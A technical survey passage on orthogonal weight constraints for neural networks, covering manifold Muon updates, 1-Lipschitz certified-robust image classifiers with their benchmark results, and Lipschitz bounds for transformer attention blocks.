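minimize tr(GᵀA) subject to ‖A‖ ≤ η and WᵀA + AᵀW = 0.

Here ‖A‖ is the spectral norm, and tr(GᵀA) is the sum of the entrywise products of G and A. Without the tangent condition, the solution is −η·msign(G), which is a Muon step.

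For a square W, projecting G onto the tangent space and then taking the matrix sign gives a tangent result, because the matrix sign of a skew-symmetric matrix is skew-symmetric. For a W with more rows than columns, G also has a part outside the column space of W. Taking the matrix sign mixes this part with the rest, so the result may not be tangent.

Bernstein posed the rectangular case as an open problem. Jianlin Su (2025), in *Steepest Descent on Manifolds*, solved it with an iterative method, and Bernstein, building on work by Su and Cesista, then derived another from the dual problem. For any symmetric matrix S, adding WS to G does not change the objective, because WS is perpendicular to every tangent A. Ignoring the tangent condition for a moment, the smallest value that any A with norm at most η can achieve is

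−η · (sum of the singular values of G + WS),

and A = −η·msign(G + WS) achieves it. Every choice of S thus gives a lower limit on the solution of the original problem. The dual problem is to find the S that makes this limit as high as possible. At that S the limit equals the true optimum.

The algorithm finds S by gradient ascent. It starts from a guess and repeats three operations:

1. Compute Φ = msign(G + WS).
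2. Measure how far Φ violates the tangent condition, H = WᵀΦ + ΦᵀW.
3. Replace S with S − αH, where α is a small step size.

When H is close to zero, the optimizer subtracts ηΦ from W and takes the matrix sign of the result to return to the manifold. If all singular values of Φ are 1 and the tangent condition holds exactly, taking the matrix sign is the same as dividing by √(1 + η²). Su warns that rounding errors would build up with this shortcut and recommends at least 32-bit precision unless the program periodically applies the matrix sign.

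Su's method finds S by solving a linear matrix equation in each round, and needed about 5 to 10 rounds on random matrices. He compared it with two approximate methods by Cesista, one of which alternates between projecting onto the tangent space and taking the matrix sign. On an example chosen to bring out the differences, Su's step achieved a first-order improvement of about 90, compared with 70 and 80 for the approximations. On random matrices, the alternating method came very close to the optimum.

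### One step in the plane

Suppose W = I and the gradient G has rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Then sym(WᵀG) has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). Subtracting it from G leaves the projected gradient, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Both of its singular values are 1, so the matrix sign does not change it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step A has rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0), and it lowers the training error by 0.2 to first order.

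The new matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1). Both singular values are 1.005, and dividing the matrix by 1.005 gives a clockwise rotation of 5.7°. A gradient ten times as large would give the same rotation, because the matrix sign discards the gradient's size.

By contrast, an ordinary Muon step followed by projection back to the manifold rotates the weights by only 2.0°. The matrix sign of G is a rotation by 18.4°, so subtracting a tenth of it from I mainly shrinks the matrix, and the projection undoes that shrinkage. This illustrates Bernstein's reason for staying in the tangent space, which is that the learning rate then nearly equals the distance the weights move.

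### Solving for the step without a loop

The ascent loop is expensive because every pass requires a matrix sign. At about 15 multiplications per matrix sign, 20 passes take about 300 for each weight matrix, while ordinary Muon needs only one matrix sign. Su had suspected that the rectangular case had no simple formula, but Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026), in *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*, found one. They proved that the tangent matrices with spectral norm at most 1 are exactly the products YW, where Y is skew-symmetric and has norm at most 1. The best step is therefore

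A = −η · msign(skew(GWᵀ)) · W,

which takes one matrix sign.

For an n × p weight matrix, skew(GWᵀ) is n × n, which can be large. If 2p ≤ n, a smaller 2p × 2p matrix contains the same information. For a 3,072 × 768 matrix, as found in a small GPT-2 model, the smaller matrix is 1,536 × 1,536 instead of 3,072 × 3,072. Solonko and colleagues tested speed and accuracy on small random matrices and did not train any networks, so the benefit in large-scale training is still unknown.

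*Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of step without a retraction. Its method, Landom, averages skew(GWᵀ) over time, takes the matrix sign of the average, multiplies by W and adds the landing method's correction. Reducing Landom's learning rate also weakens the correction, but a second version, Landom+, keeps it at full strength. With noisy gradients, the proven upper bound on the orthogonality error after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/4) for Landom and T^(−3/2) for Landom+. Both have essentially the same guarantee on how fast the gradient shrinks.

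### The case for equal singular values

A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. If each of ten square layers has a condition number of 3, the network can stretch one direction up to 59,049 times as much as another, even without counting the effect of the activations. Every matrix on the Stiefel manifold has a condition number of 1, so a layer neither magnifies nor loses any direction of its input. *Recursive Gradient Retraction Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization on Stiefel Manifolds* (2026) also mentions less redundancy between features as a reason to use orthogonal weights.

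The constraint also makes the effect of an update predictable. Take a ten-layer network of orthogonal matrices whose activations have slope at most 1 and send zero to zero. If an update changes each matrix by at most 0.01 in spectral norm, the output for an input of length 1 moves by at most 0.1. If every matrix had norm 2 instead, the limit would be about 51, because the other nine layers could magnify each change 512-fold.

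Bernstein's theory of modular manifolds extends this reasoning to networks with different kinds of layers. Each module has a function, a set that its weights must stay in, and a norm that measures changes to those weights. Combining two modules gives a new module whose norm is the larger of the two norms after each is multiplied by a coefficient. These coefficients divide the learning rate between the layers. For two orthogonal layers like those above, coefficients of 2 give each layer half of the learning rate, so a combined step of size η moves the output by at most η.

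Bernstein compared manifold Muon with AdamW at several weight decay settings by training a small MLP on CIFAR-10 for three epochs with three random seeds. Manifold Muon reached higher accuracy on the training and test images, and the singular values of the first weight matrix ended close to 1. Each step took longer than with AdamW, though using fewer ascent passes could fix this. Bernstein described the experiment as very small, with each run taking less than a minute. The comparison changed both the optimizer and the constraint, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the constraint.

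### The objection, and a test on GPT-2

Holding all singular values at 1 limits the information a weight matrix can store. An orthogonal matrix can rotate and reflect its input, but it cannot emphasize a useful direction or suppress an irrelevant one. For instance, projecting the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) onto the manifold gives the identity, which leaves every input unchanged.

Other parts of the network can make up for some of this loss. Learned scale factors between orthogonal layers can restore the missing freedom, because any square matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal scaling and another orthogonal matrix. Alternatively, *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* uses a looser constraint, the spectral sphere, that fixes only the largest singular value.

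In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) tested a different relaxation, DGram, which keeps the columns of a matrix perpendicular but allows them any length. The singular values equal these lengths, so they can differ and grow without limit. Yoshihara trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text under five combinations of constraints.

| Attention weights | MLP weights | Validation loss |
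|---|---|---|
| unconstrained | unconstrained | 3.3855 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.3679 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.3544 |
| DGram | Stiefel | unstable |
| DGram | DGram | unstable |

The all-Stiefel network had a lower loss than the unconstrained baseline, which was trained with ordinary Muon, so equal singular values evidently did not prevent the model from learning. Relaxing the constraint in the MLP blocks lowered the loss by a further 0.0135, which reduces perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.3%. This fits the objection, but the difference is small and comes from a single random seed. DGram also lets a matrix grow as a whole, so the gain may come from a better overall scale rather than unequal singular values. Multiplying each Stiefel matrix by one learned number would help separate the two explanations.

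In the two unstable runs, the largest singular value of the attention weights grew explosively. Yoshihara suggests that this saturated the softmax. Attention scores can grow with the product of the norms of the query and key matrices. If both norms rise from 1 to 10, a gap of 0.2 between the highest score and the rest can become 20. With 1,024 tokens, the other 1,023 then receive about two millionths of the attention in total. Softmax is almost flat in that region, so little gradient passes back to the queries and keys. Keeping the weights on the Stiefel manifold prevents this growth. Under DGram, the norms also grew in the MLP blocks, which have no softmax across tokens, but training stayed stable as long as the attention weights were on the Stiefel manifold.

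Yoshihara did not measure the attention scores or gradients directly, and acknowledges another possible cause of the failures. All runs used the same learning rates, but the DGram weights had no weight decay, while the unconstrained baseline used 0.1. Under Muon, that decay alone keeps spectral norms from growing much past 10, and the baseline was stable without a manifold constraint. The failures therefore show that attention weights need some limit on their size, but not that all their singular values must be equal. Bernstein himself says that hard manifold constraints may not be the right way to constrain weight matrices.

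## Classifiers built from 1-Lipschitz layers and their robustness certificates

Orthogonal weights have a clearer use in image classification, where a Lipschitz bound can prove that no small change to an image alters its predicted label. Small changes that do alter the label, called adversarial examples, are easy to find for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the example of a CIFAR-10 image classified by a standard network, ResNet-56. The margin, which is the gap between the network's highest score and the next, was 10.2, yet moving the image a distance of about 0.07 brought it to zero. A large margin therefore does not prove robustness by itself, but it gives a guarantee when combined with a Lipschitz bound.

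### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose the class scores have Lipschitz bound L in Euclidean distance. Changing the input by δ changes the scores by a vector d of length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the predicted class y and another class j then changes by d_y − d_j. Since (d_y − d_j)² ≤ 2(d_y² + d_j²), this change is at most √2 · L‖δ‖. In the worst case, one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction stays the same as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin M, so the certified radius is

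r = M / (√2 · L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141. This just covers 36/255, the usual test radius on CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that size could shift one of the image's 3,072 colour values by 36 of its 255 levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the margin to 2 but also raise L to 10, so the certified radius would stay the same.

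Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be larger than the certified radius, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

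### Why the early certificates were weak

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, add a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I for each weight matrix. Brau and colleagues show that, with suitable settings, one gradient step on this penalty is a Newton–Schulz step. Enough of these steps after every update would make W orthogonal, but running more than a few takes too much computation, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal without any guarantee. If the spectral norm ends at 1.05 in each of 20 layers, the product bound is 2.65, and every certified radius is divided by 2.65.

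Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) also used the margin. Their Lipschitz-margin training trains the network to score the correct class at least √2 · Lε above every other class, where ε is the desired radius and L is the network's Lipschitz bound. They computed L by multiplying the layers' bounds, and nothing in the architecture kept that product close to the true Lipschitz constant. If the bound is ten times too high, the certified radius is a tenth of what the true constant would allow. Both methods also relied on ReLU, which turned out to work poorly under norm constraints.

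### What ReLU cannot represent

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a plain ReLU network must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. During backpropagation, a matrix with norm at most 1 can only preserve or shorten the gradient, and ReLU multiplies each entry by 0 or 1. The gradient therefore keeps its full length only if ReLU never zeroes out a nonzero entry. If that holds for almost every input, every neuron that affects the output is always active, so the network is linear.

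A ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent even the absolute value. One can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first layer then has the column (1, −1) and the second the row (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 meets the limit but gives |x|/2, whose slope is half of what the bound permits. In a classifier, this loss of slope also reduces the margin.

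The GroupSort activation sorts the entries within small groups, which only reorders them, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger entry of each pair followed by the smaller. MaxMin can compute |x| exactly between two weight matrices of norm 1. The column (1, −1)/√2 maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the row (1, −1)/√2 maps the result to |x|.

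Anil and colleagues also proved that when a norm-limited network has slope 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This is the main argument for orthogonal layers in certified classifiers. They also proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. However, Brau and colleagues point out that this proof measures distance by the largest entry, so it does not directly apply to the networks used for Euclidean certificates.

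A residual connection can also rescue ReLU. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The residual layer x − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀReLU(Wx + b) uses the spectral norm ‖W‖. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. It is still open whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

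### Ways to build a 1-Lipschitz convolution

For a fully connected layer, the formulas used as retractions can turn a matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one. Convolutions are harder because orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel does not make the layer orthogonal. Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven solutions in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024).

BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution with a k × k kernel by combining 2k − 1 small matrices. It makes these matrices orthogonal with the Björck iteration, whose usual form is again a Newton–Schulz step. Cayley layers and LOT work in the Fourier domain, where a convolution becomes one small matrix per frequency. Cayley layers make each matrix orthogonal with a matrix inverse, and LOT does so with an iteration for the matrix sign. Both take longer on larger images, which have more frequencies. Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies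 the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution A by computing the series x + Ax + A²x/2 + …, which it stops after 5 terms in training and 12 at inference.

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), from *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022), guarantees a norm of at most 1 by dividing column i of a matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), PᵀP has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Both sums are 9, so the layer divides each column by 3, and the norm becomes exactly 1. The rescaling leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged but shrinks many others more than necessary, which may be why training drives the weights close to orthogonality. The SDP-based layer (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the norm ‖W‖ in the convex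 potential layer (CPL) with a similar rescaling, so unlike CPL it needs no power iteration.

Prach and colleagues used the same basic architecture, loss and MaxMin activation for every method, and gave each 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried four network sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent for the size with the highest certified accuracy.

| Layer | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
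|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | high | none | 74.6 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | high | Fourier transforms | 74.2 | 61.1 |
| LOT | very high | Fourier transforms | 76.6 | 64.6 |
| SOC | about 3 times the time | several convolutions | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| AOL | low for small networks | none | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| CPL | low | a second convolution | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| SLL | low for small networks | a second convolution | 75.3 | 62.8 |

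Exact orthogonality gave no consistent advantage, since CPL beat three of the four orthogonal methods. Layers with a residual connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, CPL reached a certified accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 80.1% for BCOP, the next best method. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the trained classifier must run as fast as an ordinary one. Memory can also limit the choice, since the largest LOT network did not fit on a processor with 80 GB.

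The choice of layer matters less in a stronger training setup. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested seven layer types in one architecture and added 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, even though memory limits restricted the LOT network to 2 convolutional layers, while most others had 12.

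Their own layer, BRO, came first by a narrow margin. It uses the matrix

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If V has few columns, the inverse is small and quick to compute. The formula is orthogonal without any iteration that might stop too early. LOT's iteration, by contrast, can break orthogonality when the parameters are badly conditioned, even with 64-bit numbers. The drawback of BRO is that a single layer can represent only reflections of this kind, so a network needs several layers to produce a general rotation.

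### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reported the highest published figures for Lipschitz networks with *LipNeXt*, which has no convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and mixes them again. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, and the optimizer updates the orthogonal matrices directly on their manifold. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because information could no longer move between positions.

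In the table, BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, and "generated images" means additional training images from a diffusion model. Accuracies are in percent.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
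| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

A clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 93.3% of the unconstrained residual network that Behrmann and colleagues trained in 2018, though that network was trained without generated images. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows, and for the same LipNeXt model it is 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points without generated images but by only half a point when BRONet is trained with them, and LipNeXt uses 23 times as many parameters. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and certified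 22.4%.

Increasing model size alone can lower certified accuracy. Without generated images in the training data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set. More data helps, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

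These networks compete with randomized smoothing, which can certify any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes a vote. If the leading class has probability p and the runner-up q, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This too is a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over noise smooths the vote. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each class's vote share has Lipschitz bound 1/σ, however irregular the original classifier is.

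The program can only estimate p and q by sampling. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and that published tests typically allow a false certificate in up to 0.1% of cases. A Lipschitz network needs one pass and, in exact arithmetic, never gives a false certificate. But Hu and colleagues compare accuracy only with other Lipschitz networks, so their results do not show that their network is more accurate than smoothing. Prach and colleagues say smoothing achieves state-of-the-art robustness when a denoising step precedes the classifier.

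Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to each training image and teaches the network to withstand them, without providing a guarantee. The search may miss the worst change, so the result holds only against the attacks tried. According to Brau and colleagues, the best such model for CIFAR-10 withstands attacks on 74% of test images after training on 300 million generated images. They give neither the size nor the type of change allowed, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 81.7% above.

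Certificates can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes them. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certification program and found exploitable errors in the published code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger percentage had adversarial examples within that radius. Power iteration can also inflate a certified radius, because it underestimates norms. LipNeXt avoids power iteration but trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the matrix exponential, so its Lipschitz bound of 1 depends on how well the whole computation preserves orthogonality.

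### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

A 1-Lipschitz function can represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument in response to some researchers' claim that Lipschitz networks cannot represent good enough classifiers. If a network g has Lipschitz constant K, then g/K is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, since only the scale of the scores differs. As a demonstration, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

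They blame the loss function instead. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a score f, cross-entropy with temperature τ is

ln(1 + exp(−τyf)).

An ordinary network can freely enlarge its scores, which has the same effect as raising τ, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so the choice of τ matters. For example, suppose one image is classified correctly with a score of 0.2 and another is misclassified with a score of −0.2. At τ = 1, their gradients are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.55, so the correctly classified image affects training almost as much as the misclassified one. At τ = 50, the ratio is about 1 to 22,000, and nearly all of the gradient comes from the misclassified image.

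Lowering the temperature thus favours large margins over accuracy. (The effect is reversed in Prach and Lampert's loss, which divides the scores by the temperature.) As τ approaches zero, the best 1-Lipschitz classifier becomes the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, which maximizes the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier's error can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the two classes do not overlap. By tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network without residual connections or normalization.

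Their argument establishes what 1-Lipschitz functions can classify, but it does not produce useful certificates. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and a margin of 10, its certified radius is 0.007, and dividing its scores by 1,000 leaves that radius unchanged. High accuracy at a large radius requires a boundary far from the images. Among the most accurate classifiers, the signed distance function, whose score is the distance to the ideal boundary, gives the best certificates. No one can construct it directly because the ideal boundary is unknown.

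In practice, networks of limited size still have to trade clean accuracy against certified robustness. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a large AOL network had a lower clean accuracy than LipNeXt (71.6% versus 85.0%) but certified more images at a radius of 108/255 (49.0% versus 43.3%). *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that such networks generally find it harder to fit their training data than to generalize from it. Lai and colleagues explain this theoretically. A low Lipschitz bound limits how flexibly a network can fit a data set, so training cannot enlarge the margin of every image at once.

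A loss called logit annealing gives less weight to images whose margin is already large. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284 compared with cross-entropy, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Such gains support the view that better training can still narrow the gap, though how far depends on how well separated the classes are.

### Limits on the largest pixel change

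All the certified accuracies above use Euclidean distance. Many attacks instead change every colour value slightly, with a limit only on the largest change. If each of d values may change by up to ε, the total change can have Euclidean length ε√d, so a certified Euclidean radius r guarantees robustness to these attacks only up to ε = r/√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a radius of 36/255 covers a change of 0.65 levels in every value, less than the one-level step between values in an ordinary image file. Covering 8 levels would require a radius of 1.74 and, with L = 1, a margin of 2.46.

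A network can also use the ℓ∞ norm from input to output, measuring each change by its largest entry. If its Lipschitz constant in this norm is L, an input change of size ε can lower the top score by up to Lε and raise another by up to Lε, so a prediction with margin M has a certified radius of M/(2L). Anil and colleagues trained networks of this kind, but their paper gives the condition M > Lε/2, which is too weak. For example, a network with input x and scores x and −x has L = 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, so their condition would certify any change below 1.2, although a change of 0.3 already produces a tie.

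For this distance, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest row sum of absolute values, which can exceed 1 even if the matrix is orthogonal. For example, a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ±1/32 has a Lipschitz constant of 32. Dividing the matrix by 32 brings the constant down to 1, but the layer then shrinks the Euclidean length of every signal and every backpropagated gradient by the same factor.

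## Bounding a transformer: the problem of attention

The certified classifiers above multiply their inputs by fixed matrices, so limiting the norms of those matrices limits the whole network. An attention block also mixes its inputs, but with weights that it computes from the inputs themselves. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it forms queries qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, keys kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and values vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Its output for token i is

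Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d).

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and softmax makes the weights Pᵢⱼ for each token add up to 1. The dot products qᵢ·kⱼ and the sensitivity of the output both grow with the tokens.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz bound in any p-norm, however small the weight matrices are, as long as none of them is zero. An example with three single-number tokens, 0, R and −R, and all weights equal to 1 shows why. The first token has query 0, so it attends equally to all three and its output is 0. If it moves slightly toward R, it attends more to R, and its output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to 99.3.

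The term with R² is the attention-weighted variance of the tokens, which is unbounded when the tokens can be arbitrarily large. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not bound it. Kim and colleagues warn that training may become unstable when some tokens are near zero and others are large. Attention has a Lipschitz bound on a bounded set of inputs, so a designer can either change how the block computes its scores or limit the size of its inputs.

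### Distances and cosines instead of dot products

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d and used the same matrix for queries and keys. Each token's query then equals its own key, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible, and distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, the token at 0 gives the tokens at ±100 a weight of about e^(−10,000). With separate matrices for queries and keys, a token could again divide its attention between two tokens that are far from each other, and the bound would fail.

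The contributions of many distant tokens can still add up, so the bound depends on the sequence length n. It grows roughly as log n when distance is measured by the largest entry, and as √n · log n when distance is Euclidean. The logarithmic factor is about 4.4 for a thousand tokens and 10.5 for a million. Kim and colleagues used the bound to scale attention so that a residual attention block became invertible, as in an i-ResNet.

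*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity. Its attention divides each query, key and value by √(length² + ε), where ε is a small positive constant, so no vector is longer than 1, and then multiplies the dot products by a factor τ. For vectors near zero, the division magnifies small changes by up to 1/√ε, and this factor appears in every term of the paper's bound. With ε = 0 there is no bound, and Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official LipsFormer code uses ε = 0.

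Even with a positive ε, the proven bound for a single layer is about 390 million for 128 tokens, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight norms of 1. Newhouse and colleagues used the same τ and ε, with the weight norms they measured after training, to bound a LipsFormer-style language model. They used the width of an attention head, 128, in place of the number of tokens, so their result is too low for sequences longer than 128 tokens.

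Layer normalization has the same problem when the variance is near zero. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation s, so its slope is 1/s. For example, it maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which magnifies the distance between them a thousandfold. Adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance caps the slope at 316, but twelve such layers could still multiply a product bound by 10³⁰. Qi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and multiplies by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of entries. For D = 768, its Lipschitz constant is 1.001.

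LipsFormer also initializes all its convolution and MLP matrices with spectral norm 1 and multiplies each block's output by a small learned factor α before adding it to the input. These norms and factors are not constrained during training, so the bound applies only at initialization. Qi and colleagues note that constraining the parameters throughout training would be easy, but they did not do so.

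On ImageNet, the smallest LipsFormer reached 83.5% accuracy without warmup, the usual practice of starting at a very low learning rate. CSwin, the vision transformer it builds on, reached 82.7%. The Lipschitz design may not explain the difference, because LipsFormer also adds convolutions, and removing them in shorter runs lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The shorter runs are better evidence on stability. Without warmup, training diverged when Qi and colleagues restored dot-product attention and failed to converge when they restored layer normalization. It also diverged when α started at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The network with the larger α also has a finite bound at the start, so a finite bound is evidently not enough for stable training.

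### Limiting the size of the inputs

*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* keeps the dot product but divides it by d instead of √d, and requires all queries, keys and values to have RMS norm at most 1. The usual √d suits random vectors, whose dot products are typically about √d in size, but the dot product of a perfectly aligned query and key can reach d.

Newhouse and colleagues extended the resulting bound to inputs of any limited size. Write ‖q‖ for the largest RMS norm of any query, and likewise for keys, values and changes to them. Then attention with 1/d scaling has the Lipschitz bound

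max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the total input change is ‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖. The proof follows a small change through the formula:

1. The output is Pv, so it changes by PΔv + (ΔP)v.
2. Each row of P takes an average, so PΔv is no larger than ‖Δv‖.
3. Divided by d, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their RMS norms. Every score therefore changes by at most s = ‖k‖‖Δq‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖.
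4. Softmax changes each weight by Pᵢⱼ times the difference between that score's change and the weighted average change in its row. The absolute changes in a row add up to the average size of this difference, which cannot exceed s.
5. The second term is therefore at most ‖v‖s. Adding ‖Δv‖ and taking out the largest coefficient gives the bound.

With dot products scaled by 1/d, the bound is 1 if all norms are at most 1. Scaling by a factor c instead changes the bound to max(1, cd · ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), so the usual 1/√d can raise it by a factor of √d, or 8 for d = 64. Newhouse and colleagues give √(cd) instead of cd, which is too small unless one measures changes in the queries and keys after scaling them. For example, with d = 1, c = 4, keys of 1 and −1, and values of 1 and −1, the output is tanh(4q). Its slope at q = 0 is 4, but their formula gives a bound of 2.

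The same steps also tighten the bound for cosine attention, although it still contains the factor 1/√ε. With the settings above, the bound is (1 + 2τ)/√ε = 25,000 for the largest change in any token. In Euclidean distance over all 128 tokens, it is at most 283,000, less than a thousandth of the bound from Qi and colleagues.

### From one block to the whole network

Without layer normalization, nothing resets the size of the tokens between blocks. Newhouse and colleagues therefore go through the network twice, first to bound the size of the activations and then to compute the Lipschitz bound. Both passes use averaged residual connections, (1 − α)x + α · block(x), where α is 1 divided by the number of blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. All matrix norms are RMS-to-RMS norms.

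The first pass starts from embedded tokens with RMS norm at most 1. An attention block averages values, so its output norm is at most ‖W_V‖‖W_O‖/3 times its input norm, where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices and the ⅓ is a fixed factor in the design. An MLP block with rescaled GeLU multiplies the norm by at most ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖/1.1289. After the residual connection, the new bound is (1 − α) times the old bound plus α times the bound on the block's output.

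In the second pass, a block with bound B multiplies the network's bound by 1 − α + αB. For an MLP block, B is ‖W_in‖‖W_out‖. Newhouse and colleagues divide this by 1.1289 as well, although the rescaled GeLU already has Lipschitz constant 1. The slip can lower the bound by a factor of at most 4.3 over twelve MLP blocks. For an attention block,

B = ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖) · max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

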